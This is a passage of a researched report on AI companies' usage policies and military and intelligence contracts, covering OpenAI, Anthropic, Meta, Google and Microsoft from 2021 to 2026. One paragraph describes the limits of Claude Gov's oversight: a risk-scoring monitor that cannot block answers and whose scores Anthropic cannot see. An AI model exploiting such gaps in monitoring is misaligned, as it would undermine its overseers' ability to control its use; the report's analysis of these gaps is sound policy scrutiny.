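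### The drone-swarm contest

In early 2026, an internal ethics review may have led Google to leave a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. The Pentagon had already picked Google's proposal as one of the successful entries. Google withdrew on 11 February, after the review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

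UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of the full Bloomberg story, reports that Google gave the Pentagon a different reason, a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said that the company wanted to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not address questions about the review. The order of events suggests that the review mattered, but it doesn't prove that ethics was the decisive reason. Google may really have been short of staff, or it may have chosen an excuse that would not offend a customer, much as the researcher told managers that the team was too small.

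Google had removed its pledge against weapons a year earlier, so no published rule required it to withdraw. The contest's later stages included "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination", which would have been hard to describe as non-offensive. The withdrawal disappointed several employees who had worked on the bid, but hundreds of Google's AI researchers objected to classified military work.

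The withdrawal did not keep Google out of such work. In April, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A spokesperson stressed that Google was providing access to existing models, not building special ones for the Pentagon. Google's cloud division had made a similar distinction in 2020, when it focused its deal reviews on custom work. The distinction is weak if the standard model can do most of what a custom one would.

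Anthropic entered the same contest while it was negotiating its red lines with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had reservations about building large language models into fully autonomous weapons. The company concluded that its proposal did not cross Amodei's red lines, but the Pentagon did not select the proposal. OpenAI, which asks for heightened scrutiny of systems that automate targeting, was among the companies the Pentagon selected.

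Both companies have bodies that can restrain a chief executive, but the best-known powers of those bodies do not concern individual customers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can appoint a majority of its directors. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the directors, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. A trustee who thought Amodei had misjudged the drone contest could have tried to change the board, but the deadline for bids would probably have passed before the board changed.

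## 2022–2025: usage policies for language models and the end of the military bans

Google's and Microsoft's committees could examine individual deals because there were few enough of them. Once developers began selling language models to anyone with a credit card, they could not review each use in advance. The main restriction became the acceptable-use policy, which developers mostly enforce after a violation.

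OpenAI moved from reviewing customers' products before launch to a policy of monitoring for violations in less than two years, according to its changelog. In March 2021, it added detailed case-by-case requirements for companies building products on its models. By 2022, these companies had to submit each product to an "App Review" and wait for approval. In October 2022, OpenAI let them launch without waiting for approval. In November, the month it released ChatGPT, it stopped requiring them to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead.

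Prior approval was a slow way to handle recipe apps and homework helpers, but it had let OpenAI ask a defence contractor what a product was for before anyone used it.

### What 30 developers prohibited in April 2024

Klyman's study is the best account of these policies as they stood at the time. He started from an existing list of AI developers and searched their terms of service, model licences and related documents for binding limits on use. He found 30 developers with such limits, 12 of which let people download the weights of their main model. He then read each policy line by line, listed 127 kinds of prohibited use, and recorded which of them each developer explicitly named.

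Twenty-six policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and the same number prohibited harassment. Only seven named weapons, and seven named surveillance. More policies prohibited disinformation than child sexual abuse material, which 21 named. Klyman takes this as a sign that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm or legal liability.

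The seven developers that prohibited weapons-related content were Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Stability AI and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Google was not among them, although it prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". At that point, Google had promised not to build AI for weapons itself but did not explicitly prohibit its customers from doing so.

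The French company Mistral listed 38 prohibited uses in its terms of service, including weapons, but it released the weights of its Mixtral 8x7B model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which restricts no uses. Elon Musk's company xAI released its Grok-1 weights under the same licence.

Few of the 30 developers banned weapons uses, but all of them prohibited illegal content, so none allowed customers to use a model for arms trafficking. A ban on breaking the law does little to restrict an army, however, because most of what armies do is lawful.

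Klyman's counts also miss changes in wording. OpenAI appears among the developers that prohibit weapons, even though it had deleted its broader ban on military use three months earlier. A longer list of prohibitions also isn't necessarily stricter. Developers of open-weight models named 24.5 prohibited uses on average, against 20 for the others. One of Klyman's explanations is that a developer gives up little by prohibiting a use if it can't enforce the prohibition.

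The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable-use policies, and the voluntary commitments that companies made to the US government in 2023 include reporting which uses of their models are appropriate and which are not. Neither requires developers to enforce their policies, and Klyman found that few developers explained how they did so. China's 2023 rules, by contrast, require providers to act against users who engage in illegal activities, for example by suspending their service.

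### Four changes in thirteen months

Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each dropped or made exceptions to a restriction on military or intelligence work. The old wording in this table comes from The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and Google's 2018 principles.

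| Company and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Users may not "develop or use weapons"; no mention of the military |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Nobody may use Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", or for covert tracking or battlefield management | Similar bans, but Anthropic may "tailor use restrictions" for some government customers |
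| Meta, November 2024 | No use of Llama for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | Same text, but US defence agencies and their contractors have permission |
| Google, February 2025 | Google will not pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | No list of excluded applications; a general promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights |

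OpenAI did not announce its change. Its changelog describes the new version as "clearer" and does not mention the military. When The Intercept asked about the change, spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". Felix would not say whether this ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix said OpenAI had also made the change because it wanted to be able to discuss national security projects that fitted its mission.

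Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg in *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) that the company had previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", and that many people thought it would rule out useful projects. Her examples included security tools for open-source software, which OpenAI was developing with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and early talks about preventing suicide among veterans.

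These are sympathetic examples, but the old policy did not clearly prohibit them. It listed "military and warfare" among activities with a "high risk of physical harm", and finding bugs in software is not such an activity. OpenAI could have clarified this or exempted defensive security work, and kept the rest of the ban.

DARPA had announced its security competition in 2023, so OpenAI may also have started the work before it changed the rule. The Washington Times (2024) reported that OpenAI rewrote its rules to let its Pentagon work proceed, amid confusion about whether its projects violated them.

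The Intercept asked several experts about the new wording. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, thought it put legality ahead of safety. Khlaaf argued that waging war can be legal, but that language models are biased and often wrong, so using them in war would probably lead to more civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI, pointed out that a ban on weapons leaves OpenAI free to support the command systems around them. Suchman considered it disingenuous to do that while claiming not to be involved in the use of weapons.

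Suchman's objection is hard to answer. A model that summarises intelligence for a strike planner does not develop a weapon, and whether it helps the planner use one depends on how broadly OpenAI interprets its rule.

### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic kept its bans and wrote exceptions into the contracts of what it called "carefully selected government agencies". It explained in its June 2024 announcement that its agreements should fit governments' needs, missions and legal authorities. Agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering sabotage campaigns or warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The exceptions applied only to models at the second level of Anthropic's risk scale. Restrictions on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the "design or use of weapons" remained.

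Anthropic told the public more about this change than OpenAI did about its own, describing the new uses and listing limits that still applied. The policy itself was less clear, because the June 2024 version prohibited producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons but, unlike the September 2023 version, did not mention using them.

The drawback of making exceptions by contract is that a company can expand them without changing its published policy. By 2026, the Pentagon's terms allowed offensive cyber operations, which few readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected.

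*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Claude's "constitution", a 79-page document setting out the values Anthropic wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic encourages Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. But Anthropic told Time magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on the same constitution. Abiri concludes that different rules apply "when power and contracts are at stake", and that the public may never see them.

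He also acknowledges that Anthropic restricted military use through its contracts. He mainly objects to a company deciding such questions, an objection that would apply equally to a company with stricter rules.

According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, law enforcement agencies still found Anthropic's limits on surveillance too restrictive, and the company's refusals annoyed the Trump administration.

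### Llama in the hands of two armies

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a tool called ChatBIT on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable language models (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*). The report drew on a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had further trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for people making operational decisions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command.

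ChatBIT was probably not very powerful. The researchers used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. The paper reported that ChatBIT outperformed some other models, but did not explain how performance was measured or say whether the army was using ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang also found a paper from a Chinese state aviation company on using Llama to train strategies for jamming electronics in the air, and another on using Llama in policing.

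Meta's licence prohibited all of the military work. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta could do little else, because it had no access to the researchers' copy and a lawsuit against a Chinese military academy would probably have failed. RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies, also described enforcement as difficult because anyone can modify a model after its release.

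A licence can also fail with more cooperative users. Responsible AI Licenses are a standard type that limits how a model may be used. Klyman cites an argument that people who receive a model under one may pass it on without having to enforce the limits, and that the original developer can't sue the next recipient for breaking them.

The licence probably had more effect on American defence contractors, which Meta could realistically sue. Meta gave them permission within days of the Reuters report. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Llama was available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. He named 14 partners, including the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to help technicians repair aircraft. Scale AI was adapting it for work much closer to combat, "planning operations and identifying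 adversaries' vulnerabilities".

Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that one family of open models would probably become a global standard, as the Linux operating system had, and that an American standard would be better for America and other democracies. The ChatBIT paper complicates this argument, because the PLA can use a global standard too. Clegg could reply that China was developing its own models anyway. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar".

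Meta also had a commercial reason to show that open models served national security. Meyer (2024) noted in Fortune that US export restrictions can apply to open-source encryption software unless anyone may pass it on freely. He wrote that Meta would not want the government to apply the same logic to AI, and might struggle to persuade it that truly open models were in the national interest.

Meta never added the exception to the military clause. Its 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still prohibits "military, warfare" uses, so someone who read only the policy would conclude that Lockheed Martin was in breach. Meta had waived the clause for the American companies most likely to obey it, but it still applied to the PLA, which had ignored it.

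In August 2026, Meta released a newer open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under the Apache 2.0 license, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That license does not bar armies from using the model.

### Google removes its pledge

Google's pledge had limited what Google itself would build, whereas the other three companies' rules applied to their customers. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post in February 2025. They described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead it. They also argued that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security.

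Margaret Mitchell, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, replied that Google was erasing the work of many people inside and outside the company. She expected it to start working on technology that could kill people.

Hassabis and Manyika gave a reason for working with democratic governments, but Google had never ruled that out. Because a democracy can use AI to injure people or to conduct surveillance that violates international norms, their argument does not explain why the company needed to drop its limits on those uses.

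After Google removed its published promise, it could still refuse any contract, and its reviewers could still object, as they apparently did to the drone-swarm contest a year later. But reviewers and employees who wanted to protest could no longer cite the promise.

### The Pentagon's awards of 2025

On 16 June 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Its examples of what the models would help with were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and "proactive cyber defense". The Pentagon's contract notice, however, described prototypes for national security challenges in "both warfighting and enterprise domains".

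Four weeks later, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with the same $200 million ceiling for each. The office wanted the companies to develop "agentic" workflows, in which models carry out a series of steps on their own, for military work, and its head, Doug Matty, mentioned warfighting, intelligence and business systems (CDAO, 2025). Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reported that xAI was also making its products available for the government to buy.

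These awards did not guarantee the companies the full $800 million. When the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, it committed just under $2 million. But the companies had other reasons to want the work. Anthropic, for example, planned to build prototypes trained on the Pentagon's own data, and already had Claude running on classified networks through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.

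Three of the four recipients had relaxed their rules in the previous 18 months. The evidence that they did so to win these contracts is strongest for OpenAI, because Makanju had openly connected its change to work with the Pentagon. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic, whose 2024 exceptions were for foreign intelligence analysis, and for Google, which had sold to the Pentagon throughout the years of its pledge.

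The Pentagon did not yet insist on unrestricted use, at least in public. OpenAI wrote that every use under its contract had to be consistent with its usage policies. Anthropic advertised its "strict usage policies" as one reason Claude was suitable for sensitive national security work. Within eight months, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open conflict over the company's restrictions.

### The published rules in late 2026

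Small customers now face more detailed rules on weapons and surveillance than in 2023. OpenAI's weapons ban now covers procurement and explicitly includes conventional weapons. The company also prohibits using faces or other biometric data to identify people in public spaces in real time, and building face-recognition databases without the consent of the people in them.

OpenAI has also brought back prior approval for some customers. By October 2025, it prohibited any use for national security or intelligence purposes without its review and approval, and it added law enforcement to this rule in the version that took effect in November 2026. On paper, this is stricter than the policy of January 2024, under which an army could use ChatGPT for anything that did not involve weapons or harm. Unlike the blanket ban of 2023, however, the rule lets OpenAI approve an army's use, and an approved army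 may receive exceptions that the public does not.

Anthropic's policy has developed in a similar way. In 2023 it covered weapons in a single line, and it now has six separate prohibitions, covering matters such as fire control and weapons testing. The 2023, 2024 and 2026 versions all ban battlefield management. Anthropic has loosened its restrictions for governments almost entirely through contracts.

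Until at least June 2024, Anthropic prohibited every law enforcement application apart from office work, finding missing people and a few related tasks. It now prohibits particular uses, such as suggesting whom to arrest, and any others that violate or impair people's liberties or rights. Anthropic described the 2025 rewrite of this part of the policy as a clarification that did not alter what was allowed, but the default appears to have changed. In 2024, police had to assume that a use the policy did not mention was forbidden, whereas today it may well be allowed if it does not threaten anyone's rights.

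### Refusing customers by country or owner

Anthropic refused to serve China in 2024, but its policy only prohibited giving access to people and organisations "located in unsupported locations", so a Chinese firm could get around it by opening a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. In September 2025, Anthropic began refusing any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in a region it does not serve.

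Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data. It also worried that such customers would build services for hostile armed forces and train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. The concern about distillation is partly about national security and partly about competition, and the two are hard to separate.

Many developers restrict customers or uses for commercial reasons. Of the 30 policies that Klyman studied, 16 prohibited customers from building a competing service, and another six prohibited them from training other models on the developer's outputs. Meta requires companies with more than 700 million users to ask for a separate Llama licence, a rule that affects only a handful of its largest rivals. For Llama 4, Meta also denied companies based in the European Union the rights to models that handle images as well as text.

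An ownership rule is easier to enforce than a ban on military use. Anthropic can check who owns a company before giving it an account, without judging whether help with image recognition will be used in a drone. It can also cut off a customer it has misjudged, which Meta could not do to the makers of ChatBIT. But the rule does not cover a company in which Chinese investors own 45%, and a buyer could evade it by buying through a reseller or using an account in someone else's name. Anthropic prohibits both methods but can only enforce that ban when it detects them.

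Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to Amodei (2026) in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He cited this as evidence of the company's commitment to defending America's lead in AI. Anthropic had therefore shown that it would give up substantial revenue to refuse customers, but in a case where the US government had good reason to approve.

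## 2021–2025: cloud contracts with Israel

Anthropic can apply its ownership rule before it sells anything, but a cloud provider that already stores a government's data may not find out for years what the customer is doing. By then, the provider may have given up the right to stop the customer. Both problems arose in Israel, where Google and Amazon won a large government contract in 2021 and Microsoft sold to the military separately.

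### What Google and Amazon agreed to

In May 2021, Israel signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon Web Services that covers AI tools as well as storage. The two companies had beaten Microsoft, Oracle and IBM to provide cloud computing for the country's public sector and military, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services* (2021). Google hoped to earn up to $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 by also selling to Israeli banks and other companies from its new data centre.

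Google knew before it bid on Project Nimbus that it would have little control over how Israel used its services. Its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that Israel could use them to violate human rights, including in the West Bank, according to Deccan Herald's *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software, according to internal documents described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy hired by Google to vet the deal, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military, but Google later made them available to the Ministry of Defense.

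The reviewers had identified the main problem, but they could only advise. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to approve the bid personally, fully aware of these risks. A Google representative in Israel said that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had also given his approval (CTech's *Only the State of Israel will decide*).

The full contract is secret. Much of what outsiders know comes from an overview on Israel's procurement website, described in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024). Israel adjusted the two companies' service agreements, and only these "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply. The Finance Ministry would not release them. Communications Today reported that one of the ministry's lawyers, Zviel Ganz, told reporters in 2021 that the companies could not shut down services or deny them to particular government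 bodies.

The Guardian obtained leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a final version of the contract, and reported on them in October 2025 with two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of the +972 article, Google and Amazon may not suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of service, and they face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. This is close to the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon later demanded, except that the law is foreign to the two American companies.

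The documents also describe a secret signal for alerting Israel when a foreign court orders Google or Amazon to hand over Israeli data and forbids them to tell Israel. The company must pay Israel a sum in shekels based on that country's dialling code, such as 3,900 shekels for Italy, whose code is 39. Google called any suggestion that it evades its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon said it had no process for getting around confidentiality orders. Israel's Finance Ministry denied compelling companies to break the law and said the agreements protect the country's vital interests.

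Israel understandably wanted some of these terms. Its ministries would run on foreign companies' computers, and the officials who drafted the contract had in mind the risk that a shareholder vote or staff protest could end their access. But the same terms protect the tax office and the army equally, so the companies cannot cut off one and keep serving the other.

### How the contract fits Google's policy

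Google has repeatedly said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable-use policy. The standard terms prohibit uses that can cause death or serious harm. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees the same assurance in October 2024, when one asked how Nimbus fit with the AI Principles, which still included Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance.

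The assurance may be accurate but mean very little. According to a second internal report, written after Google won the bid, Israel agreed to the acceptable-use policy. But Google considered a breach unlikely, because it saw the policy mainly as a rule against harmful content such as computer viruses, which a government was unlikely to post. Where Google's terms conflict with the government's requirements, the interpretation that favours the government prevails.

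Google also says that Nimbus "is not directed at" classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. This statement describes the contract's purpose but does not prohibit any use. The internal reports list unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and for Shin Bet, the domestic security agency, and mention a separate contract for classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked whether it was involved in the classified contract. Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned arms maker, is a confirmed Nimbus customer.

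The 2018 principles probably did not forbid any of this, because the principal purpose of a general-purpose cloud is not to injure people, even when an arms maker rents it.

### The Google dismissals of April 2024

Google and Amazon workers wrote an anonymous letter pressing their employers to cancel the contract. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the letter as an example of AI workers intervening in geopolitics. The protest grew into a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied Kurian's office. Police arrested nine people that evening.

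Google fired 28 employees the next day and more the following week. The campaign put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had been personally involved in disrupting its offices, while the organisers said some were bystanders.

In 2018, Google did not fire the thousands of employees who signed the letter against Project Maven. Occupying an office is more disruptive than signing a letter, which explains part of the difference in Google's response. The labour market had also changed. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with 44 people who organise technology workers in the United States, describes mass layoffs and increasingly common retaliation. The scarcity of AI specialists, which gave them bargaining power in 2018, did not protect most of the industry's staff.

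Leaving Nimbus, as the protesters demanded, was also much harder for Google than leaving Maven. Google could leave Maven by letting an 18-month contract lapse. Nimbus runs for an initial seven years, Israel can extend it to as many as 23, and an early exit would reportedly bring penalties. Google stayed despite the protests, but Nimbus remained a grievance among staff and later featured in the union campaign at Google DeepMind.

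### Microsoft's first review finds nothing

Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender, reportedly in part because it would not accept all of Israel's demands. It sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli military under other contracts, to which its standard terms applied. Those terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

In early 2025, the Associated Press reported that several subscriptions to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, were tied to Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit (Manila Bulletin, *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*, 2025). Employees had also been protesting. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. They interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or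 that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

In the same statement, Microsoft admitted that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that the ministry's government cloud ran on other companies' systems. Microsoft did not say until September that it also does not open what customers store on Azure. The finding of "no evidence" was weak because the reviewers had not looked at the data most likely to contain evidence.

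A few days later, an engineer interrupted chief executive Satya Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual developer conference, and the company fired the engineer. In July, 60 investors asked Microsoft to review how it monitors customers who misuse its AI tools. Together they held $80 million in shares, a tiny fraction of the company.

### The phone-call archive

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. They had spoken to 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

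According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the Israeli military's Unit 8200 could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to store far more, and met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate, customised area within Azure. By July 2025, the Israeli military was storing 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. It is unclear from the documents cited in the article how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

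Intelligence sources said the archive had helped to prevent attacks on Israelis. Three said officers had also used it to plan airstrikes in Gaza. One described searching it for an excuse when the army wanted to arrest someone but had no good reason to.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended the meeting for only ten minutes, and that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military said it follows international law and that lawyers supervise its agreements with companies. The military later said Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with what Microsoft found the following month.

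On 15 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a second review because the report contained "additional and precise allegations". On 26 August, protesters, including two current employees, occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Within days, the company dismissed those two employees and two others who had protested on its campus.

On 25 September, Smith told staff that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including particular storage and AI services.

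### What a provider can learn without opening the files

Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, said that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and other business records. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers looked at the recordings, because the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments.

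Microsoft's rule against reading its customers' files is sensible, because a cloud company that checked them for abuses would be a poor choice for a hospital or a newspaper. But the rule means that enforcing a ban on mass surveillance depends heavily on leaks. Amazon says it can't see its customers' workloads either.

A provider can still learn a good deal from its business records, which show who the customer is, how much it stores and where, which AI services it pays for, and what the provider's own engineers have helped to build. If a signals intelligence unit needs storage for an enormous number of audio files, that is a strong hint about how it is using the service. Microsoft presumably had most of these records in May, and some of the leaked documents were its own. But it had no specific allegation to check them against, or perhaps did not want to find one.

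Some employees may have known more than they could report. An intelligence source told +972 that managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to be told exactly what the project was, but that it was easy to guess. At Google, the Nimbus contract provides for a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who receive information they are not allowed to share with the company. Under such an arrangement, employees could know about a breach but be barred from telling the company, leaving it unable to act.

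### What stayed and what changed

Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with software, professional services, cloud computing and AI services such as translation, and to help protect Israel from cyberattacks. In *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025), Human Rights Watch published a letter in which rights groups asked Microsoft to suspend any other business that contributed to abuses. Lawfare, a website on national security law, reported that Israeli officials had told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the cut-off and had backed up its data. The unit reportedly planned to move the archive to Amazon.

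In November 2025, Microsoft added a "Trusted Technology Review" section to its internal reporting portal, according to GeekWire. Employees can use it, anonymously if they wish, to flag a product or deal that may violate company policy. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against them, but the new section does not give them a right to refuse work.

Microsoft announced further steps in June 2026, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. It is strengthening its review of national security deals before signing, when a provider can most easily ask what a customer wants the storage for. It will also reconsider sensitive contracts when circumstances change, such as when a war begins, and look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. The step on clearances suggests that Microsoft sees a problem with what cleared staff can tell it, although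 the summary does not say so.

The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* criticised the report for leaving out staff departures at Microsoft Israel. Reports had appeared a month earlier that the company had fired its general manager there, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

### Why Microsoft acted

The timing suggests that the press investigation prompted Microsoft to act. Months of protest had led only to a review that cleared the military. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days after the August article, and within seven weeks it disabled the kinds of service the article had described. It rejected the protesters' broader demand to end all business with the Israeli military.

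Staff still mattered, probably more as sources than as protesters. The investigation relied on Microsoft insiders and internal documents, and the protests may have encouraged people to talk. Smith also announced the decision in a message to employees, writing that many of them cared about the subject.

Google had faced a longer staff campaign than Microsoft and several damaging leaks without withdrawing anything from Israel. One likely reason is that Microsoft could enforce its standard terms, while Google would reportedly have had to pay penalties under its contract for doing the same. Nobody has published evidence about Nimbus as specific as the phone-call archive, so we cannot tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

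Legal risk in Europe is another plausible motive for Microsoft's decision, but there is little direct evidence for it. Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead courts to restrict services to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Smith mentioned the storage in the Netherlands but justified the decision by citing Microsoft's terms of service and commitment to privacy.

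In December 2026, two advocacy groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). The complaint concerns data linked to an Israeli government smartphone app that Palestinians use, and it again relies on documents from a whistleblower inside Microsoft. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain violations.

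## December 2025 to March 2026: the Pentagon demands "any lawful use" and Anthropic refuses

Since March 2025, the Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude for national security agencies, through platforms run by other companies. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. Microsoft could switch off part of the Israeli military's storage because the files were on its own servers, but Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon. The following winter, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over two bans that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

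### What Claude Gov's terms allowed

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material, which the commercial Claude may refuse to handle. By January 2026, the looser version of Anthropic's usage policy that applied to the Pentagon permitted some intelligence collection. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets with no human involved.

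Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block an answer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also built safeguards against the two uses into its models. Safety training may have made Claude Gov reluctant to answer some requests, but the court described no mechanism that could enforce either ban.

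The Pentagon seemed content with these terms. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in one of its later lawsuits, the Pentagon did not object to either ban when it started using Claude Gov, and officials called Claude "far and away the best" model.

### "Any lawful use" becomes an order

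In September 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give the Pentagon's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. The Pentagon now asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

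On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that made this request a general rule. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

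The memorandum applied to all suppliers, so Hegseth was not singling out Anthropic at this stage. It probably also left his negotiators less room to compromise, because an exception for one company would have led the others to ask for one too.

Other parts of the memorandum help explain why Anthropic was uneasy. Hegseth wanted AI agents to support battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. He told staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what people want. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute.

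The board was mainly meant to speed up matters such as testing, certification and contracting. But its powers show a weakness of "any lawful use" as a safeguard. Some limits on military AI exist only as Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change or waive without asking Congress.

### The emails between Amodei and Michael

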